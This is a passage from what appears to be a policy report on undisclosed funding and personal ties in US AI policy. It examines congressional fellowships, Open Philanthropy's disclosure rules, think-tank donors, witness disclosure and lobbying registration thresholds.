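Zwetsloot said that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, steer fellows to particular offices or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon was getting started. He called the idea that money motivated the group or its grantees "misguided". Both men pointed out that other organisations also paid for technology fellows in Congress.

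Politico found an August 2022 document that complicates the claim about screening. In it, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Although this isn't a test of belief, it tells potential applicants what the funder cares about, and some will decide whether to apply on that basis.

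### Disclosure or recusal

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico he wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He thought that funding the fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide Open Philanthropy's role. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby group using a seemingly independent foundation to put foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

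The charge of hiding goes somewhat too far. Horizon's website listed the fellows and their backgrounds, which is how Politico learned about the fellow from OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy described the fellowship on its own site. But Skaggs's remedy is sound. A senator who takes on a fellow should be able to learn, without relying on press reports, that one foundation pays for most of the programme and that the foundation's main donors have invested in an AI developer.

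Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, wanted more than disclosure. He said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. Such a recusal rule would cover nearly all of an AI fellow's job, so a Senate office that wants help with AI would have to assign its AI specialist to other work.

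A narrower recusal rule could work. A fellow who still owned shares in a former employer could avoid working on any bill that would affect the company's value, and a fellow whose sponsor was lobbying on a bill could leave that bill to colleagues. The office would lose the fellow's help on only a few matters.

### When companies pay

Stretton described Horizon's programme as the AI industry putting its own staff into Congress. That description fits Open Philanthropy only loosely, since its money came mainly from Facebook shares. It better fits a programme that the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) launched the same autumn. Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia together provided about 35 per cent of the funding for six new AI fellows. The rest came from foundations, nonprofits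 and individuals.

The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was still advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. He suggested it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July 2023, then asked friends at the companies for money. He said he had acted on his own initiative. By October the fellows were working for Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly and for the Senate Banking Committee. Two of the six had worked at big technology companies. Heinrich and Rounds, whose offices were among the Senate's most important on AI, now relied on fellows from both Horizon and AAAS for help with the subject.

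AAAS has placed scientists in government for 50 years, mostly with money from federal agencies, science foundations and nonprofits. Company funding departed from that model, and Google and OpenAI were first-time donors. AAAS said the companies had no influence over who became a fellow or where fellows worked. Horizon defends its independence from Open Philanthropy in the same way, so anyone who accepts this defence from one programme should accept it from the other. The companies had a more direct commercial interest in AI rules than Open Philanthropy did, but AAAS would say what share of the money came from them, while Horizon would not do the same for its largest donor.

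Stretton also objected to the AAAS cohort, comparing it to banks paying for the staff of the committee that oversees them. Zach Graves, who runs the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-centre technology think tank, was harsher about two fellows at the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. He thought the arrangement was probably legal but almost certainly unethical, and he disliked the corporate logos attached to the fellows. However, the logos were the plainest disclosure in any of these programmes, and removing them would have made the arrangement look better while leaving the public less informed.

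TechCongress has tried to avoid conflicts of interest. Travis Moore, a former congressional aide, founded it with money from the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but by 2023 it had stopped taking corporate money and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations. It recruits people with a general interest in technology, and Moore treats an applicant who wants to work only on AI as a warning sign. Generalists are less likely than AI specialists to depend on AI companies or AI safety donors for their next job, but they may also know less about AI.

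Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes a different model, FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, which trains people who already work in Congress or the administration. No outside group needs to pay their salaries, so the conflict over pay disappears. FAI can still influence them through its choice of speakers and reading, and the fellowship doesn't add staff to offices that have too few experts.

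Some programmes also fund others. Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 for the 2023 cohort from what Zwetsloot described as "leftover general funds", so the money cannot be traced to any one donor. Cause IQ, a service that compiles nonprofits' tax filings, also lists Horizon grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and about $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, which has funded technology staff in the executive branch. A TechCongress fellow can therefore receive no corporate money and still depend partly on Horizon's donors.

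### What the rules require

Politico wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress and in federal agencies. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, repeated this claim, and so did the Washington Examiner two years later. The Act is an incomplete guide to what is allowed in Congress, because the House and Senate have their own rules on people paid by someone else.

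House members may not supplement their office budgets with private money, and the House Ethics Committee's *Volunteers, Interns, Fellows, and Detailees* records that an earlier ethics committee extended this ban beyond money. Having staff on an outside salary would normally break the ban, but the House Ethics Committee makes an exception for fellowships that are "primarily of educational benefit to the individual" and give special interest groups no undue advantage. POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* quotes a further condition, apparently meant to stop a fellow's work from benefiting the sponsor except by "broadening the individual's knowledge".

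These conditions come close to what Stretton wanted, but they are hard to enforce. In its tax filings, Horizon describes the fellowship as an educational experience for experts that also gives policymakers access to expertise. Education may well be the main benefit for a recent graduate, but that is harder to say of a senior fellow with 12 years' experience who advises top officials. The conditions also leave unclear whether a gain for one of Horizon's donors would count as a gain for the sponsor. Because the House does not treat fellows paid by outside organizations as its employees, the House Ethics Committee can only recommend that offices hold them to House rules.

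The Senate relies more on reporting. Under Rule 41, when someone works for a Senate office for more than four weeks on pay from outside the US government, a supervisor must tell the Ethics Committee who pays them and how much, according to the committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025). A separate public report covers full-time fellows who have served more than 90 days in a calendar year, according to the committee's *Form 41.4*. The text of Rule 41 in Budget Counsel's *§441 Rule 41 Political Fund Activity Definitions* also treats some of these people as Senate employees for the purposes of the Senate's code of conduct.

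The 90-day rule can delay Form 41.4 for months. A fellow who starts in mid-October has fewer than 80 days left in that year, and the count restarts in January. The form would therefore not be due until about the beginning of April, nearly halfway through a one-year placement.

Compliance has been patchy. POGO examined 442 forms that Senate fellows filed between April 2016 and July 2018. About 14 per cent (roughly 60) did not identify who paid the fellow, and about the same share left out the amount. The House had no comparable requirement, and POGO urged it to adopt one. Even a fully completed Senate form would usually name only the organisation that pays the salary. A Horizon fellow's form would therefore name Horizon, but not its funder Open Philanthropy or the donors' investments. Skaggs's demand for full disclosure is mostly about this missing information.

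Congress is much stricter about travel. House members and employees must get the Ethics Committee's approval before taking a privately paid trip on official business. Within 15 days of returning, they must file a disclosure form with the Clerk of the House, along with the approval papers and the sponsor's certification, according to the House Ethics Committee's *Highlights Overview Booklet* (2024). These filings are public and itemise the costs. They matter for AI policy because FAI co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. If a House aide went on one at a private sponsor's expense, anyone could look up who paid for the flight and the hotel.

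A fellow could work on AI bills in the House for a year at a salary of $130,000, and POGO could not find a House rule that would require anyone to publish who paid it. Congress may regulate trips more closely because a trip is a personal benefit in a way that a salary for work is not. But the fellowship is the more serious tie by the National Academies' criteria, which are the value of the interest and the length and closeness of the relationship. The House could correct this by requiring the same disclosure for fellowship salaries that it already requires for travel expenses such as hotel bills.

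### What has changed at Horizon since 2023

Horizon has grown and raised its pay since Politico wrote about it. Most fellows had a base salary of $105,000 in 2023, and the 2027 salary is 24 per cent higher. In July 2026 Horizon also advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends experienced people to executive branch offices to work on AI security. The placements last a year (fundsforNGOs, *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)*, 2026). Fellows earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and pay for senior fellows starts at $250,000 (Ogar, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*, 2026).

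These salaries are in tension with what Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023. He did not want to pay so much that Horizon attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. The new programme instead aims to fill urgent gaps with people who already know the work, and they are expensive to hire. But the higher a fellow's outside salary, the more they give up by staying on as a public employee.

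By autumn 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon and FAI also ran a three-day workshop in August 2026 for people considering careers in AI policy, and covered all participants' travel and accommodation, according to Harvard University's announcement, *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). The placements and the workshop make it harder to portray Horizon as an arm of one party, though both parties could still be hearing from people with a similar outlook.

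The Examiner later applied Politico's concern to limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority for the best chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. The timing is weak evidence of influence, because a senator who already favours export controls is likely to want someone who understands them. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagreed about the controls, and some have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI.

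Tax filings now partly answer the question Zwetsloot left open. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon had spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. For 2024, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust, with the stated purpose "health", and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both organizations run donor-advised funds, so the filings don't show whether this $10.9 million came from new donors or earlier ones.

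Horizon told the Examiner that its many donors span the ideological spectrum. That may be true, since its supporters in 2023 already included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Outsiders could check the claim if Horizon published a list of its major donors and the share of its funding each one gives. Horizon would need consent only from donors who had asked for anonymity.

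### Could Congress pay for its own experts?

Even critics of these fellowships mostly agree that Congress lacks expertise. About a decade before Politico's articles, Moore was working on a cybersecurity bill for Representative Henry Waxman and could find nobody in Congress to answer his technical questions. He asked a big technology company instead, and his discomfort with that led him to start TechCongress. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that less than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs go into government. Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors, so it has a reason to stress the shortage, but people without that incentive say much the same. An aide to Senator Wyden told Bordelon that congressional offices were badly underfunded and that fellowships were an essential way to recruit specialists.

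An office that turns down a fellow will seldom find a disinterested expert instead. It is more likely to rely on briefings from company lobbyists, who have no duty to the office, so critics should compare fellows with those lobbyists. Moore argues that fellows who understand technology help Congress resist pressure from the industry. His argument is plausible, though it rests on experience rather than on any study of what offices did with and without fellows. It supports having fellows but does not justify keeping their funders obscure.

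Fellowships are a poor way to build lasting knowledge. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, pointed out that most fellows leave within a year or two. In 2023, two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress, but fewer than a third could. Zwetsloot himself has said he hopes programmes like Horizon's will one day be unnecessary.

Congress once had its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. The office produced about 750 reports at the request of committee leaders, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved its work. Republicans under Newt Gingrich closed it in 1995 as part of a drive for smaller government. By then it cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Graves thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. In 2019 the Government Accountability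 Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls the team better than nothing but not a full replacement.

For now, private donors are more willing than Congress to pay for expertise on the scale of a congressional technology office. In late October 2026, Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology, which would have to answer lawmakers' questions within two weeks. The bill's co-sponsors include the Republican Jay Obernolte. Will (2026) notes in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that similar bills have failed before, that Congress had about two months left to pass this one, and that it specifies no funding. The most recent request for such an office was $6 million. That would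 cover a year's pay, benefits and training money for 40 fellows at Horizon's standard 2027 rate, and Good Ventures gave Horizon almost twice as much in 2023.

Public funding would not remove every conflict of interest either. Under Takano's bill, the office could bring in scientists and engineers who are on leave from universities, research groups and industry for up to a year. An engineer on leave from Google, for example, would know a lot about AI but would expect to return to the company within a year.

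## What do grantmakers and think tanks reveal about their funding and ties?

Open Philanthropy, which started the Horizon Fellowship and is now called Coefficient Giving, used to publish more about its staff's personal ties than it does now. In March 2017 it recommended a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research group. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. Under "Relationship disclosures", Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its own technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

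On its grant page, Open Philanthropy said it wanted to work closely with a leading AI organisation and thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, a view based largely on its technical advisers' opinions. Readers who reached the end of the page could see that at least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI, which received the grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed the conflict of interest but did not say whether it had consulted either adviser about this grant, or whether Karnofsky had stayed out of any part of the decision.

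### Why Open Philanthropy stopped publishing its ties

In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that its views on what was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees unnecessarily. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed in order to understand a grant. It kept the OpenAI disclosure, presumably for one of those reasons.

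Open Philanthropy still required staff to disclose relationships internally. It did not want to rule out every grant that involved a personal connection, because it thought it would lose some of its best opportunities. That is a reasonable argument against automatic recusal, but not for telling the public less. Privacy is a reason to tell the public less, and it is a stronger reason for a junior employee's former partner than for a director about to join a grantee's board.

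Open Philanthropy had already become less transparent in September 2016, when it stopped writing in depth about most grants. Before then, it had defended its occasional short entries as a way to save staff time. It also wanted to be able to leave out sensitive details without the omission looking unusual. But once short entries are normal, readers cannot tell whether an entry is short to save time or to leave out an awkward tie.

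Some effective altruists have objected that Open Philanthropy could now make a grant like the one to OpenAI without publicly mentioning the relationships behind it. They have also asked whether stricter recusal rules would have changed decisions about OpenAI. Others reply that Open Philanthropy was candid about the OpenAI grant, and that Moskovitz's later investment in Anthropic did not go through Open Philanthropy.

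Moskovitz has described the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, as a conflict-of-interest appeals board for Open Philanthropy, according to *Criticism thread*, a post on the forum. *Criticism thread* found few specific criticisms of Open Philanthropy there and invited more. But since 2017, the forum's users have been able to challenge only the ties they happened to hear about.

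### Coefficient Giving's rules today

Coefficient Giving says that each of its grant investigators keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that could overlap with their work. The list should cover family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, professional mentors and mentees, and anyone who supports the investigator financially. Investigators must update it at least once a year.

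The legal team then reviews the list, consulting the organisation's leaders and sometimes the investigator. It can recommend that the investigator tell the grant's other approvers about the conflict, that an independent reviewer evaluate the grant, or that the investigator withdraw completely. The choice depends on how strong the conflict is, how much it could bias the decision or make it look unfair, and whether another suitable reviewer is available. When work on a grant or renewal starts, the investigator must make sure their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and any steps the legal team requires.

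As written, this comes close to what the National Academies committee recommended. It could be weaker in AI policy for two reasons. The field is small, so the investigators with the closest ties may also be the hardest to replace. A typical grant also now needs active approval from only one other person, so "disclosing the conflict to other approvers" may mean telling a single colleague.

Staff also need approval before accepting any outside payment, and must disclose gifts worth more than $50 that they cannot politely refuse. They may not trade securities on an internal restricted list. Failing to disclose a potential conflict can count against an employee's performance.

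The current policy has a section on nonprofit boards that Open Philanthropy's 2025 version lacked. It discourages staff from joining boards, especially those of grantees, because a director's duty of loyalty to the nonprofit can conflict with their job. It suggests attending board meetings as observers or giving detailed feedback instead. In 2017, by contrast, a seat for Karnofsky on OpenAI's board was one of the main reasons for the OpenAI grant.

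The public can read a summary of these rules but cannot see the investigators' lists, the restricted securities, the legal team's decisions or how often anyone has withdrawn from a grant. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the rules are sensible, but not whether staff follow them. The summary covers "team members" and does not discuss the investments of Moskovitz and Tuna, who still provide most of the money, so outsiders also cannot tell whether the rules deal with the donors' own interests.

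Smaller funders can have conflicts of interest because of who funds them. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, makes grants for work on AI and other long-term risks. Open Philanthropy had paid EA Funds' entire operating budget and a substantial part of the fund's grant budget, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's archive of an EA Funds announcement. EA Funds disclosed this and said it wanted to become less dependent. But under its plan, Open Philanthropy would match other donations to the fund two to one, up to $3.5 million, so two-thirds of the money raised within that limit would still have come from Open Philanthropy. A group that Open Philanthropy had turned down could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund for a second opinion and still be asking for money partly from Open Philanthropy.

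Money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund is easier to trace. If a think tank's website names the fund as a donor, readers can find out that much of that money probably came from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

### RAND and the Anthropic trust

In spring 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND, one of the largest US think tanks, grants of $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could decide how to spend both, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. That September, Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of the company's board and is meant to hold the company to its public mission.

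RAND told Politico that it had reviewed Matheny's seat on the trust for conflicts of interest, that he was a "financially disinterested trustee", and that strict guidelines prevented funders from influencing its analysis. But conflicts of interest can also be non-financial. A trustee helps choose the people who run an AI developer, while the head of RAND advises Congress on how to regulate developers. Before joining the trust, Matheny had recommended policies to the House Science Committee that included licensing for advanced AI. He left the trust in December 2023 to prevent conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which cites a footnote in an Anthropic announcement. Resigning was safer than relying on the review because it ended the overlap between his two roles.

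Other think tank leaders have since joined the trust. In June 2025 Anthropic announced the appointment of Richard Fontaine, chief executive of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which works on AI and national security. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, joined in January 2026. If a seat on the trust could conflict with RAND's policy work, it could also conflict with the AI work of CNAS or Carnegie. Each institution should at least explain why it reached a different conclusion from Matheny's.

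Open Philanthropy's October 2023 gift to RAND, another $10.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, shows what readers lost when Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationships. The public entry names Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, as the person who recommended the gift. It does not mention that both men helped to govern Anthropic. Muehlhauser was one of its four directors at about that time, and Matheny was a trustee of the trust that appoints directors. Open Philanthropy said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. It had also supported RAND before Matheny joined the trust, so there was an ordinary reason for the gift.

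In May 2025 Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $2.5 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) lists the same four uses as the 2023 entry: a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a research centre on China and a fund for research on emerging technology. Neither entry gives the amount for each use. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* is more informative because it describes a separate $6 million gift that went entirely to one named centre.

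### What RAND discloses now

RAND discloses more than it might about where its money comes from, but little about amounts. Its *How We're Funded* page, updated in October 2026, names funders that gave at least $100,000 in the 2025 financial year. One is listed as "National Philanthropic Trust (as recommended by Coefficient Giving)". Without the words in brackets, a reader would not know that Coefficient was involved. RAND also lists Jaan Tallinn, Longview and Microsoft's Dutch arm.

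The same list also has entries for three providers of donor-advised funds, the National Philanthropic Trust, Vanguard Charitable and Fidelity Charitable, that don't name who recommended the gifts. RAND may not know who is behind every such gift, or may have promised not to tell. But the Coefficient entry shows that a think tank can name the source of a donor-advised gift when the source agrees.

The list gives no amounts for individual funders, but tax filings supply some. Good Ventures gave RAND $39.3 million in nine grants in 2023 and 2024, according to Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*. That averages nearly $20 million a year, or about 4 per cent of RAND's $470 million revenue in 2025. Federal agencies supplied about 71 per cent. RAND as a whole would survive the loss of Coefficient's money, but its AI researchers might lose their jobs. The institution-wide figures don't show who pays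 for that team, which readers of a RAND paper on AI need to know.

Another episode from 2023 shows that a donor list can't help outsiders ask who paid for a proposal they don't know exists. In April, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network. He said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and its authorship off the public internet. RAND told Politico that the plan was not yet final, which is a common reason to keep a draft private, and that Open Philanthropy's money had not affected its recommendations.

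### CSET and CNAS

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) depended much more on Open Philanthropy, which gave it $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. Matheny was its founding director. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's funding. CSET confirmed that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor but said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations. It also pointed out that some of its researchers emphasised the harms AI was already causing.

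CSET's reply answers the charge that the funder dictates conclusions, but not the concern that depending on one donor narrows what researchers choose to study. The variety of CSET's research is some evidence against such narrowing, but people who worry about present harms and those who worry about extinction can both support positions that suit the funder.

CNAS has more varied funding. Open Philanthropy gave it several grants for research on AI, including one in 2020 for the work of Paul Scharre, who later called for licensing advanced AI. CNAS replied that it takes no institutional positions and accepts money from many sources for purposes that fit its mission. The lack of institutional positions matters little here, because a funder that has chosen a particular researcher does not need the institution to take a position. But the grant does not show that the money changed Scharre's mind.

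CNAS has several funders with different interests. They have included Google, Facebook and Amazon, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Ro Khanna's AI Academic Roundtable Stacked with Big Tech-Connected Scholars*. CNAS also received $1.42 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024, the second-highest total among the think tanks in Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026). The Quincy Institute is itself a think tank that campaigns against what it considers an overly militarised US foreign policy. Having this mix of funders makes CNAS less dependent on any one of them, but it also means that readers have to know which of them paid for a given paper.

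### Company money and missing donor lists

Research groups have adopted different rules about money from AI companies. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has support from Google and Microsoft, and says it refuses donations that might compromise its independence. The Centre for the Governance of AI takes no money from for-profit companies and relies on foundations and individuals. New York University's AI Now Institute started with money from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, then stopped taking it and became more critical of the industry. Its leaders may have refused the money because they were already becoming more critical, so the refusal may not be what freed AI Now to criticise.

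After Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, held a closed meeting with academics on AI in February 2024, the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project found that 15 of the 22 participants had ties to big technology companies that Khanna had not disclosed. Khanna had promised "objectivity" from people outside the companies. Some ties were substantial, such as consulting for Meta or a $690,000 gift from Microsoft. Others were remote. The group counted the law professor Lawrence Lessig partly because a nonprofit whose board he had chaired until 2007 received company money. The 15 also included Deborah Raji, who had told Politico that Open Philanthropy's network could help the biggest AI companies. Counting all these ties alike shows how common they are among AI experts, but does little to identify which experts have a serious conflict of interest.

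Some think tanks, including the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), do not publish their donors. Brian Miller, a nonresident fellow at AEI, testified about AI before Congress's Joint Economic Committee in June 2024 (Miller, 2024, *Joint Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth*). Outsiders cannot tell whether AEI's donors include AI developers, their investors or anyone else with a stake in AI. They do know that Open Philanthropy funds CSET, so CSET's critics can object to a specific funder.

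A think tank that does not list its donors is not necessarily funded by companies. The America First Policy Institute, which also names no donors, told Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine, that it takes no money from corporations or governments. This may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it, and it does not rule out donations from a wealthy individual with shares in an AI company. Such secrecy is common. The same article cites a survey in which only 35 per cent of North American think tanks disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67 per cent in Asia.

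### How outsiders rate openness

Two projects score think tanks on how much they disclose. Transparify rates policy groups around the world, awarding up to five stars for what each group publishes on its own website. Two raters work separately, a third person settles any disagreement, and the group can challenge the result before publication, according to Transparify's *What do we rate?*. The Quincy Institute began scoring US think tanks in 2025. Its *Big Ideas and Big Money* describes a simpler test of five yes-or-no questions.

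| | Transparify | Quincy Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Five stars | Donors' names, exact amounts and purposes | Donors' names and exact amounts, updated every year |
| Amounts in bands | Up to four stars | Up to four stars, with at least four bands |
| Anonymous donors | At most three stars if they give over 15% of the money | One star lost if any gives $10,000 or more |
| Old information | One star lost after two years, all after three | One star lost without yearly updates |

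Transparify counted 25 transparent think tanks in 2013 and 92 in 2018, including RAND, according to its *Featured Five-Star Transparency*. Part of the increase may reflect more ratings, since transparent groups can ask Transparify to rate them. Most of the 200 or more think tanks it had rated were still not transparent. It had also created a "deceptive" category for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, whose website had not revealed its largest donor. Transparify last updated its think tank ratings in 2018, before most of the money for AI policy arrived.

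The Quincy Institute first rated 50 leading US think tanks and found that 9 were fully transparent about their funding, 23 were partly transparent and 18 revealed almost nothing. It gave four stars to CNAS and to itself, and none to AEI. By March 2026 the project covered 75 think tanks, and about 40 per cent disclosed no donors. By the project's criteria, RAND would probably earn two or three stars for its current list of funders, because the list is public and up to date but gives neither exact amounts nor ranges.

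A think tank can score highly even if readers can't see all its conflicts. Transparify says it does not rate the transparency of funders, so a think tank could list "Vanguard Charitable, $2 million, AI research" and earn full marks even if the money came from an Anthropic founder. Neither scale measures personal ties, so Fontaine's seat on Anthropic's trust cannot affect CNAS's score.

The Quincy Institute's dollar totals also leave out foundations and individuals, because tracking every donor was beyond the institute's resources. They cover only foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors, so most funding for AI safety work does not appear in them. This choice also suits the institute's campaign against military spending, but anyone can check the scores against the think tanks' websites.

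### What Congress asks its witnesses

The heads of RAND and CSET both testified about AI before the House Science Committee on 22 June 2023 (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Open Philanthropy had given RAND $15.5 million that spring and had provided most of CSET's funding. House rules did not require either witness to disclose this funding to the committee.

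The House's "Truth in Testimony" rule requires witnesses who do not speak for a government to submit a curriculum vitae and disclose federal grants and contracts from the past 36 months, as well as money from foreign governments, if these relate to the subject of the hearing. They must also disclose whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of any organisation with an interest in the subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*, the committee must publish this information no later than a day after the witness appears. The rule does not require witnesses to disclose money from US companies, foundations or individuals, so a witness whose whole salary came from OpenAI or Coefficient Giving would not have to list it as funding.

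The question about fiduciaries covers some private ties. If Matheny had testified to the House about AI while serving on Anthropic's trust, he would probably have had to answer yes. But on the form that the House Energy and Commerce Committee used in June 2025, witnesses only tick "yes" or "no" and are not asked to name the organisation. The head of a think tank might tick "yes" because of the think tank itself, and committee members would have to search the witness's curriculum vitae for any other ties.

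Witnesses can also testify solely on their own behalf. Ramzanali (2025), in *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, gave the title "Director of AI and Technology Policy", named "self" as the entity represented and answered "N/A" to the question about grants. Nothing suggests this was improper, but the form shows how little the rule may reveal about an AI expert. The House Rules Committee told POGO that disclosure depends on how the invitation is worded. A witness invited as an individual need not disclose their employer's funding, even though they were probably invited because of their job.

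POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* reported poor compliance at three House committees from 2016 to 2018. About 10 per cent of nongovernmental witnesses before the Foreign Affairs Committee had filed no form. For the Armed Services Committee, about 77 per cent had no form available to the public, partly because the committee had not posted all the forms it received. Witnesses decided for themselves which funding was "related" to a hearing. None of the Atlantic Council's witnesses listed any foreign money, although the United Arab Emirates had given the think tank at least $1 million in 2017.

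Withholding information from a committee is a federal crime, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Dark-money think tanks dominate House Foreign Affairs witness list* (2021). But POGO found that a witness who broke the rule risked little more than criticism on the House floor. A resolution in November 2021 would have barred witnesses who knowingly gave false disclosures, but the House did not adopt it, according to the bill tracker Legilist. The resolution would also have replaced the general question about fiduciaries with one about organisations that receive certain foreign money, which would have revealed less about ties to AI companies.

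The Senate has no equivalent rule, so Alstott did not have to file even the limited House form when he testified about AI's existential risks before a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, said the testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

The Quincy Institute wants both chambers of Congress to require witnesses to disclose private conflicts of interest on a form, even when they testify as individuals. It also proposes a law requiring nonprofits that try to influence policy to name corporate and government donors who give more than $10,000. A think tank would have to disclose such a gift from Google or Lockheed Martin, but not one from Coefficient Giving or Jaan Tallinn.

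## What do lobbying and election laws force AI policy groups to reveal?

Witness forms apply only to hearings, and most attempts to shape an AI bill happen elsewhere. In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which Congress tightened in 2007, covers paid contact with federal officials. The Foreign Agents Registration Act covers people who act for someone abroad. Election law covers spending to help or defeat candidates, and groups on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on this in 2026.

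### Who must register as a lobbyist

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, an employee counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 per cent of their working time over three months on lobbying, including preparation for those contacts. A lobbying contact means speaking or writing to a member of Congress, a congressional aide or a senior executive branch official on the employer's behalf about a law, rule or federal policy.

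Registration also depends on how much is spent. A think tank or company with its own lobbyist must register if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter. Both figures date from January 2025, and the next adjustment for inflation is due in January 2029.

The time test leaves out many experts. For an AI analyst who works 60 days in a quarter, the threshold is 12 days, so the analyst could spend 11 days preparing for and attending meetings with Senate staff without counting as a lobbyist. A think tank that divided 40 days of such work equally among four analysts could do two-thirds of a full-time lobbyist's work without registering.

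Registered groups file a quarterly report that lists their lobbyists, the bills and subjects they worked on, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. It also estimates their lobbying income or spending to the nearest $10,000. It does not list the officials they met or what they asked for, so a reader can learn that a group lobbied the Senate on a licensing bill, but not whether the group wanted it to pass.

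A lobbying report names the client but seldom the client's funders. A registrant must identify an outside organisation only if that organisation contributes more than $5,000 to the lobbying in a quarter and takes an active part in planning, supervising or controlling it. Even then, the registrant can usually leave the name off the form if the client's website lists the organisation as a member or contributor. Congress aimed this rule at the blandly named coalitions that companies set up to lobby for them, and it works reasonably well for those, but it does little to reveal philanthropic funding. A foundation that provides 60 per cent of a think tank's budget need not be named if it leaves the lobbying to the think tank's staff. The rule also exempts individual donors, so a wealthy investor in an AI company could pay for a lobbying campaign, and even help to plan it, without being named.

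### AI policy work outside the Act

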